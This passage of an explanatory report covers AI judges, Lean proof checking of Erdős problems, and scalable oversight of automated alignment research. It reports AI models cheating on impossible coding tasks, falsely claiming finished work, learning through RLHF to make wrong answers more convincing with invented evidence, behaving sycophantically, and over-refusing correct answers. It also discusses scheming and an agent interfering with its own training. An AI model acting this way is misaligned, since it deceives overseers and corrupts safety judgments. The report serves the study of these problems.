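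High agreement can also reflect how common one answer is. At least two of the three experts gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but this always happens when a question has only two options. The experts scored only 0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The team replaced alpha with their own measures because they thought a single differing answer lowered it too much. Correcting for chance would expose the judge that passes everything, since its agreement is exactly what you would expect from a judge that ignores the answers.

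Directly measuring how often a judge detects errors requires many known errors. Even if a judge catches all 30 serious errors in a test, its true miss rate could be close to 10%, at 95% confidence. If five answers in 100 contain such an error, an expert would have to read about 600 answers to find 30. At 15 minutes each, that would take 150 hours, assuming the expert misses none. Planting errors, as Ejaz and colleagues did, takes much less work, but deleting a phrase from a good definition may not produce the kind of mistake a model makes when it misunderstands a subject.

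## What is left to check once every step of a proof or program is verified?

A judge that misses one error in ten is unreliable for checking a long proof, because a single bad step can invalidate the whole proof. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing the proof in a formal language and having a computer check every step. Much recent AI work uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker with a large library of formal mathematics called Mathlib.

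### What does a proof checker guarantee?

A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the definitions, earlier results and a few axioms.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe how to check proofs from AI models that might try to cheat. They ask models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures from the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their software compares each submitted theorem with a trusted copy and rejects any mismatch. It also rejects proofs that leave a gap, add an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, or redefine a term to make the theorem easier. A proof that passes is correct, so nobody has to read it to find out whether the theorem is true.

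But someone has to translate the problem from ordinary mathematics first, and the kernel doesn't judge the translation. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (An interval that includes its endpoints is compact.) For a nonempty compact set K, the correct translation is:

there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

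A translator who swaps the two phrases gets this instead:

for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)

Anyone can prove the second version by choosing x = y, but that doesn't show that a maximum exists. If the translator keeps the right order but omits "nonempty", the theorem is false, because an empty set has no x to choose. Lean accepts all three as properly written statements. A proof of the easy version could be mistaken for a solution to the real problem, whereas the false version can only waste a solver's time.

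### A missing condition

Erdős's problem 728 was once missing a condition. Write n! for the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Given two positive constants ε and C, the early version asked for whole numbers a, b and n such that:

- a and b are both greater than εn
- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!
- a + b > n + C log n

Suppose ε is 1/10 and C is 1, and let a, b and n all be 1,000. Then a + b − n is also 1,000, so the second condition only requires that 1,000! × 1,000! divide itself. The sum of a and b is 2,000, well above the required 1,007. Setting all three numbers equal works for any ε below 1 and any C, provided n is large enough.

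The corrected version considers only small values of ε and adds an upper limit, a + b < n + C′ log n, for every C′ greater than C. If C′ is 2 and n is still 1,000, a + b must be below about 1,014. With a also still 1,000, b would have to be both less than 14 and more than 100, so the trick fails.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 Lean statements, traces this mistake to the original question. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the question's intended meaning was still unclear when an AI system first solved the problem. However, the problem now counts as fully solved by AI.

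Programs can have the same fault. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker can confirm this for every possible input. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a clinic could verify that its software always states a test's detection and false-alarm rates correctly, but the software could still send everyone who tests positive the misleading reply from the screening example.

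Kekatos and colleagues write that "verification presupposes a specification." None of the work they survey formally specifies how to turn a public claim into one that a fact-checker can test.

### Correct solutions to the wrong problem

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a website listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened. The agent wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and its own AI verifier passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Mathematicians then reached a definite verdict on 200:

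| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

About four-fifths of the 63 technically correct solutions therefore answered a different question from the one meant, a form of conceptual error described earlier. The usual cause was a term with more than one accepted meaning. The website explained its conventions, but the team had not given them to Aletheia. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had left something out. The statement of Problem 75, about colouring infinite graphs, matched a paper by Erdős, but his wording in that paper was flawed. A stronger version of the problem was missing a limit on the size of the graph.

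A proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed solutions, but it could have accepted the other 50 if the formal statement had contained the same misreading. It also could not have shown that nine of the 13 intended problems already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues at first counted nine new solutions, then cut the number to four as they and outside experts found earlier work.

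These figures come from one agent working on a list that included many obscure problems. Giving it the website's conventions would probably have prevented many of the misreadings. AI has since solved much more important problems. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the result to a leading journal without hesitation.

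Misreadings also occur when the proofs are in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. Experts on the team checked each of the nine statements against the original conjecture. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, and Adamczewski later found that the nine statements came from seven problems, of which four were unambiguously resolved.

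The answer to problem 741, one of the other three, depends on how "density" is defined. The density of a set is the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to it, as N grows. If this share doesn't approach a single value, a mathematician can use the highest value it keeps returning to (upper density) or the lowest (lower density). The first part of the problem asks whether every set of numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density can be split in two so that the sums within each part also have positive density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the answer is no if the share must approach a single value, yes for upper density, and still unknown for lower density.

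AlphaProof Nexus also solved a version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions. Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions. The agent could not settle that version directly, but a numerical search found a possible counterexample, which the agent proved correct.

### How often do translations go wrong?

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured mistranslation on 227 statements from university textbooks. Their main system was GPT-5.2 with search, a drafting tool and error messages from Lean. It produced 198 statements that compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as properly written. Two AI judges rejected 67 of these, and a majority of three human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 did not say what the textbook said. At least 27% of the compiled statements were therefore mistranslated.

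With error messages from Lean, GPT-5.2 wrote many more statements that compiled, but the judges rejected a larger share of them. Without any tools, it wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With error messages alone, it wrote 203, and they accepted 127. Rejections rose from nine to 76 because a model can fix a compiler error by changing the theorem's meaning.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, wrote statements that compiled for about 95% of the textbook items. GPT-5.2, now acting as the judge, rejected 54 of these statements, but a closer AI review found that only four of the 54 were real mistranslations. The true number may be higher, since nobody reviewed the statements GPT-5.2 accepted, and Opus helped review its own work. The textbooks may also have been in the training data for both Astra and Opus.

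As translators improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections become false alarms. Let e be the share of compiling statements that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. Then:

share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If m and f are both 10%, this share is 79% when 30% of the statements are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are wrong. This applies Bayes' rule as in the screening example, with mistranslations in place of the disease.

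People make these mistakes too. Contributors to DeepMind's collection have fixed 291 faulty statements, which *Formal Conjectures* sorts by cause:

| Cause | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translation misrepresents the text | 140 | It omits a condition that the text states |
| A Lean definition behaves unexpectedly | 103 | Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a rule meant for positive numbers has to hold at 0 as well |
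| The source leaves a convention unstated | 23 | The problem is meant only for sufficiently large numbers |
| Someone miscopied the source | 15 | "At most" becomes "exactly" |
| Lean reads the notation differently | 9 | A bracket is in the wrong place |
| The original mathematics is faulty | 1 | Problem 728 |

An audit of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and the rest simpler problems, found that at least 14 did not match their source. Seven of these were slightly different but no easier, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, so an AI system could have received credit for proving an easier theorem.

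Translation is least reliable when the original text is wrong, which is when a checker is most needed. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts found that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to swap a matrix's rows and columns, and the system corrected it because the step would not compile otherwise. It had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning, even when the student was wrong. The AI judges that Ejaz and colleagues tested similarly filled in the missing phrase in a definition and then accepted the definition.

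### How can people check a statement?

Expert reading is the only method that can reveal an intention nobody wrote down, as Green's reply did. But experts can overlook how Lean defines things. According to one textbook statement in Zhang and colleagues' test, a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition of the translation but doesn't contain the identity, so the translated theorem is false. One human reviewer gave the translation 10 out of 10, while the other two gave it 5 and 2.

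Testing obvious simple cases, such as the zero matrix, would have exposed this error. Tsoukalas and colleagues used such tests on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Before attempting a conjecture, their agent had to prove that the formal definition produced the sequence's first few known terms. This test catches a definition that starts in the wrong place, but not a missing condition that matters only for large numbers.

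Another check is to prove consequences that should follow from a definition. For example, a good definition of density should imply that the even numbers have a density of one half, and DeepMind's collection includes a proof of this. This check would catch a badly broken definition, but it couldn't settle the ambiguity in problem 741, because the exact, upper and lower densities of the even numbers are all one half.

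DeepMind also runs its AlphaProof system on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and most of the results reveal mistranslations. A quick proof of a problem that has been open for decades is a warning sign of a mistranslation, as it would have been for the early version of problem 728. This method is less useful if the wrong statement is about as hard as the right one, because AlphaProof may not solve either.

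Evaluators can also translate the formal statement back into ordinary language. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a model then turns that translation into a second formal statement, and software tests whether the two statements are equivalent. If they aren't, the meaning probably changed in translation, but equivalent statements may still contain the same mistake, since a model that misreads "density" once may misread it again. This method also can't restore a condition missing from the source.

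These checks work best when people do them before anyone has a solution to defend. DeepMind's collection already had Lean statements of two problems when mathematicians announced solutions in 2026. One solution was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain polynomial maps can be reversed. The other was for the Hopf problem, which concerns the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. Formal proofs of the existing statements confirmed both solutions.

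### Correct proofs that people have yet to understand

Machine-checked proofs like these are correct, but people still need to read the theorem carefully. In 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and released a Lean proof based on the collection's statement. The official prize problem lists four alternatives, and the proof establishes the two that allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Someone who knew only that AI had "solved Navier–Stokes" might wrongly conclude that the proof also covers a fluid with no outside force.

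A proof can also contain more than the theorem it proves. In Adamczewski and Bloom's project, GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures over all its attempts. One of them, problem 74, was about infinite graphs in which every finite piece is almost bipartite, meaning that two colours are enough once a few edges are removed. Under the formal theorem, three colours are enough for the whole graph if the number of removed edges grows slowly enough. The theorem doesn't include a specific rate, but the proof appears to contain one, about log n / log log n, which mathematicians found only by reading it.

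Adamczewski and Bloom say that people have not yet properly "digested" these five proofs. Bloom has written informal explanations as placeholders until experts produce full papers. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and while trying to understand its disproof, he found a more natural way to explain it using lattices, which are regular grids of points.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI makes it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. For the 2027 conference, each paper therefore needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the result, why it matters and the main ideas of the proof. According to the *Author Video Instructions*, the author must be visible, and reviewers may reject a paper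 solely because the talk is poor.

The conference calls its new policies experiments. The video is a fairly weak test of understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch it, which may matter with 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Authors may use AI to organise the talk, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. When Hestenes interviewed physics graduate students, his follow-up questions often showed what they had not understood.

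## Why do undetected conceptual errors matter for AI-run research?

A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true before anyone understands the proof. Most research has no such check, so people have to judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. Judging this gets harder as AI systems do more of the work. A mistake could be especially harmful in AI safety research, where the conclusion may be that a new AI system is safe to release.

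One proposal is to have AI do much of that safety research. In 2023, OpenAI formed a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to try this. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, within four years (AXRP, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Leike told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic partly because evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

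If people cannot reliably judge AI work on their own, they will need methods that help them supervise it, known as scalable oversight. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that existing methods may not be good enough.

### The argument, premise by premise

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people study the next, more capable one. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the estimate is reassuring, the developers deploy that agent, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the research agents are not scheming either, so the danger they describe is error rather than sabotage.

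The argument starts from the premise that this research needs judgements without clear criteria. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then decide what the results imply about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "fuzzy" task, because reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Proving a theorem is a "crisp" task by comparison, since experts can agree on whether a proof is correct.

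Suppose a model tells no lies in 1,000 simulated conversations. A report could describe this result with 100% factual precision and still make a conceptual error by concluding that the model will be honest in real use. If the model could tell that the conversations were simulated, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The next premise is that human judgement is systematically flawed on some hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning that people tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether despite a lack of evidence for it. People do other fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though they would struggle to write down the criteria.

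If reviewers share a blind spot, they will all miss the same errors, and an AI trained on their verdicts will learn to make those errors. Bowkis and colleagues add that such errors will be harder to find in AI-written research than in human research.

Later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity corrected physicists' mistaken belief in the aether. The last premise is that alignment researchers can't count on such a correction, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI agents must do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time, and that training them to win human approval won't ensure this.

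The aether shows that a whole field can be wrong, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens or how much of alignment research is at risk. The argument is strongest where a judgement is hard to check and determines whether developers release a system.

### Why might AI errors be harder to spot?

Review increases the proportion of errors that are subtle, whether a person or an AI made them. Suppose a set of papers contains 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. After review, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain, so the share of subtle errors rises from 50% to 90%.

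Training for approval can make this worse. If it teaches an AI to make 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones, the total is still 100, but 82 pass review instead of 50. (All these figures are invented.) Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimises AI work for approval more strongly than human work.

They also expect AI agents to make mistakes that people would not. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested could learn the test's purpose from the file name. A reviewer who is used to human mistakes might not think to check the name. The physics test described earlier gives this some support, since GPT-5.2's most common wrong answers often differed from the students'. But strangeness can also make a mistake easier to notice, as when GPT-4 mentioned birds and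 fish in feedback on a table of dogs and cats.

Agents can produce research faster than people can read it, and reviewers under pressure to keep up are likely to miss more errors. Agents may also begin to design the metrics that other agents optimize, and a flaw in one metric would then affect all the research based on it. Eventually, an argument that a very advanced system is safe might use concepts that no human reviewer could follow.

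Current models already present failed work as successful. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. They accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch for now. The prediction that later errors will be harder to catch rests mainly on the argument about training, which researchers have tested in several experiments.

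### How can the whole be wrong if every part is right?

Bowkis and colleagues also claim that a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if no single piece of evidence in it is badly wrong. In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. Together, the papers are very reassuring if they are independent. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do, and if that theory is false, all ten could be misleading.

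To see how much this matters, suppose that developers run ten tests for a fault, and each test misses it 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that all ten tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that they all miss the fault if it is:

chance that all ten miss the fault = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

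This is about 500 million times as high as the first figure. More tests of the same kind barely help:

| Number of tests | Chance that all miss the fault, if independent | Chance that all miss it, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

After three tests, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the assumption. More tests that rely on it would leave the risk at 5%, but a single test that doesn't, with the same 10% miss rate, would cut the risk to about 0.5%.

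The safety assessment itself is a probability, so the error carries over to it. Suppose the developers think beforehand that there is a 20% chance that the model has the fault, and that a model without it passes every test. If the model passes all ten, Bayes' rule gives a chance of about one in 40 billion that it has the fault, provided the tests are independent. With the shared assumption, the chance is:

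(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 0.012

That is about one in 81. Both assessments use the same ten results, and a claim checker would confirm that the model passed each test. The developers combine the results incorrectly, much as the reply in the screening example gave wrong advice despite correct percentages.

Checking papers in pairs for shared assumptions may miss the problem. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. For example, three tests might each miss a fault half the time, with the third missing it exactly when the first two both miss it or both catch it. The result of any one test doesn't help predict the result of any other. Yet all three miss the fault a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if they were independent.

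Errors can be correlated across papers because the agents may share training data and weights, and the human reviewers may share biases. These correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time. Using only a few key papers would make their connections easier to trace, but people would then have to trust whoever chose the papers, which might be another agent.

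This part of the argument applies to any large body of evidence, including one that people produced, so it doesn't depend on AI errors being unusual or hard to see. How much it matters in practice depends on how likely the shared assumptions are to be false. The 5% above is made up, and nobody has a good way to measure the real figure.

### Does training for approval make wrong answers more convincing?

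The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used human judges. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first to give answers with high predicted ratings.

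Wen and colleagues trained small models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. To imitate a hurried reviewer, the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

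Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made people more likely to approve wrong answers:

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Some of the new errors were conceptual. The models' faulty causal arguments were often easy to recognise before training but subtler afterwards. The models also quoted invented evidence more convincingly. One incorrect program from a trained model passed every test its human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the judge's first test.

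Later work casts doubt on what caused these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the story task. The code cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from the remaining text. The model that predicted the ratings was not given the story at all. Neither model could identify the right answers, so training could only make the arguments sound more persuasive.

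Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot ratings, a newer model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and truth disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little but didn't get worse as its reward rose. Their results reverse the original finding on accuracy in the one setting they tested. They did not repeat the human judgements or retrain the programming model.

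*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that many developers shorten long inputs, and that hiding the story imitates reviewers who don't have time to check a long source. The second point fairly describes hurried review, but Wen and colleagues had presented their setup as standard training, and most developers would try to give a model the text it was being asked about. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence about what happens when the training process can't distinguish a right answer from a persuasive one, the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

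Newer experiments mostly use AI judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on the ones it accepted. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between accuracy and the acceptance rate did not widen.

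The accuracy was so low because Zhou had made the model answer without working through the problems. If a is the model's accuracy, w the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of right answers that it rejects, then:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × w − a × r

This gap can never be more than 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy, so a model that is nearly always right can rarely mislead its judge. When the model could show its working and was about 84% accurate, the gap was only nine percentage points. The danger is greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

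Adding judges did not solve the problem. Zhou tried a panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three did. Training against the original judge raised the share of wrong answers that passed this panel from 44% to 65%. Making the judge commit to its own solution before assessing the answer worked better, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem itself, as it can with school maths. Nobody has an independent answer to whether the next AI system is scheming.

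*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tests whether a model also learns its judge's mistakes and carries them over to new questions. It reports 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model usually memorised it, but little of the effect reached new questions. This suggests that isolated mistakes in review don't spread far.

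But when a judge rejected most of the correct answers in one category, the effect did spread to new questions. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. Its overall accuracy and its rate of saying "I don't know" did not reveal the problem, and replacing the judge with a vote of five judges did not prevent it. When Yue and Vance then used a less strict judge and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers, the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%.

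The experiment supports the distinction that Bowkis and colleagues draw between random and systematic mistakes in human judgement. It also shows how an average can hide the damage. Yue and Vance found the missing capitals because they knew which category to test. The experiment doesn't show that training makes errors more convincing, because these small models learned to withhold right answers rather than defend wrong ones.

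Researchers are also trying to train models to behave well under stricter review than they received in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels each training example with how strict its evaluator was, then uses a strict label when testing the model. This cut the average rate at which a model wrongly agreed, a form of sycophancy, from 47.9% to 21.6%. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in three. The researchers could tell which runs had failed because they knew the right answers, but reviewers of a hard-to-supervise task would not know them.

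### Can people judge human-level AI research?

A few months before Bowkis and colleagues published their paper, Leike (2026) set out the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved*, saying that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Leike now works at the AI company Anthropic, which measures alignment with automated audits. One AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model, and another grades the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal over six months in 2025, and fairly simple changes to their training had large effects.

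His main argument is that people don't have to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, by themselves. They need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Researchers could read and understand the model's work because it would be at a human level and in their own field. The model could then work on aligning a superintelligence.

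This contradicts the premise that human judgement is too flawed to supervise the research, at least in the early stages. Leike also disputes how much the research depends on fuzzy judgements. He thinks developers can already measure progress in many areas, and could write rubrics for others and improve them until they are hard to exploit. Choosing which ideas to pursue takes only a small part of researchers' time, so automating the rest of their work would still speed them up greatly. Where an AI's judgement was poor, researchers could have it try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments.

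But Leike admits his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. He also describes current alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce.

Repeating an experiment is a good defence against chance results and simple mistakes, but a much weaker one against a shared assumption, because ten repeats would all fail together, like the ten tests above. Being able to read the research isn't a complete defence either, since physicists could read each other's papers about the aether. When a reader raised the problem of correlated errors, Leike agreed that it was a worry. He expects people to keep reviewing the important results for a while, which would give them a chance to notice and correct for such errors. This should work for errors that the reviewers can recognise, but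 not for those that come from a bias they share with the AI.

### Evaluating the process as well as the output

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more detailed case in 2025. He agrees that evaluation could be the main obstacle but thinks there is a real chance of overcoming it, partly because people can evaluate both a piece of research and the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because of what they know about its authors.

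Evaluating an AI's process means learning how the model behaves on tasks that people can check, and whether that behaviour carries over to tasks they can't. Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems they can't mark. They could also study what happens inside the model as it works.

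Carlsmith therefore argues that reviewers can rely on more than their judgement of the finished work. But a model that aims to be right and a model that aims to look right to people may give the same answers on problems that people can mark, and differ only on problems that nobody can mark. This is why Carlsmith emphasises looking inside models as well as testing their behaviour.

He also divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, and some can be tested by experiment, as in most of biology or physics. He is fairly optimistic about both, since people have a good record of judging experimental science and companies will want to automate it anyway. He is more worried about conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about whether a claim is right.

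On this view, hard-to-supervise judgements are a smaller part of the work than Bowkis and colleagues fear, and AI that is good at experiments could help people find better ways to evaluate them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI researcher as good as the best human experts won't take major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But he accepts that assessing whether it is safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. A shared assumption does the most damage when this evidence is combined.

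### Automating problems with measurable success

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have since shown how much research AI can do when success is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten known faults in AI models, including sycophancy, deception and making claims that a source does not support. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods, trying them on a small model and comparing scores on several public tests.

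For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. That comparison favours the agents, since they could refine their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not.

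In an early trial closer to the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, their version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' paper and dispute none of its premises. They chose problems where a test decides whether a method works, so that a person's mistaken judgment could not let an error through. Their results show that a useful part of alignment research can avoid hard-to-supervise tasks. They also found that when agents tried to raise their score on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so it makes sense to use tests that don't share the same weaknesses.

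People still had to choose the tests and decide what the scores meant. For example, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. Scores on following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by about ten points or more for five of them, but every method passed the check because each fall was small enough to be due to chance. If the ten results were independent and a rise was as likely as a fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. They were not fully independent, because they used the same questions and some of the methods started from the same model. Even so, the ten results together suggest that the methods make models worse at following instructions, although no single result establishes this. Chen and colleagues report the falls and say that their check can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged.

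One could also accept Bowkis and colleagues' premises but deny that false confidence would result, because people who know that AI-written research contains hidden errors will trust it less. They might get much less value from a million AI-written papers than one would expect from so many, but they would not necessarily release a dangerous system.

Such caution would help only if people apply it to the evidence as a whole. Suppose reviewers distrust the ten tests and assume that each misses the fault 30% of the time instead of 10%. If they still treat the tests as independent, they will put the chance that all ten miss it at about six in a million. The actual chance is at least 5%, because the tests share an assumption that could be wrong. To get near that figure, reviewers would have to identify the shared assumption and estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

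## Can critique, debate or decomposition help a weaker judge find the error?

AI systems might help a judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, find an assumption that the judge would otherwise miss. A system can divide a hard question into easier ones (decomposition), point out flaws in an answer (critique), or argue against another system in front of the judge (debate). To expose a conceptual error, the system has to show the judge why the true parts of an answer don't support its conclusion.

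### Dividing the question

In decomposition, an AI system breaks a question into sub-questions, breaks those into smaller ones, and stops when a person can judge each answer directly. A rule then combines the answers on the way back up:

answer to a question = combining rule(answers to its sub-questions)

If every question has ten sub-questions, two rounds of splitting produce 100 small questions.

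Decomposition has the same weakness as a claim checker if nobody judges the step from the answers to the conclusion. In the screening example, a system deciding what someone should do after the positive result might ask only about the four facts in the original reply, and a person can confirm all four answers. If the system then concludes "start treatment at once", the confirmed answers don't show whether that advice is good, because good and bad advice can rest on the same answers.

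The system could also ask the judge whether the four answers justify treatment. That is the hard part of the original problem, but the system can divide it further. Of 1,000 people, how many have the disease? How many of those ten test positive? How many of the other 990 do? Most people could follow these steps to the answer, which is that 9 of the 98 people who test positive have the disease. But the system has to know to ask how common the disease is. A system with the usual misconception wouldn't ask, and a judge who sees only its questions may not notice that one is missing.

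Some parts of a research question also stay hard to judge after the question is split. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant one experiment is to whether the next AI agent is scheming. A mistake there could spoil any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. They still think decomposition is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research. They also warn that existing methods have no good way to recombine parts that share an assumption.

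### Training a critic

A critic is a model that reads an answer and describes its flaws, so that a reviewer knows where to look. One way to train a critic is to use known errors. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant subtle bugs in AI-written code to create examples for training a model to find bugs. Another way is to reward the critic whenever it persuades a judge. This doesn't require known errors, but it rewards a persuasive false complaint as much as a true one.

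Early results were encouraging. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which AI critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that McAleese and colleagues' AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people did. People preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The critics also invented bugs, though a person working with a critic invented fewer than the critic alone.

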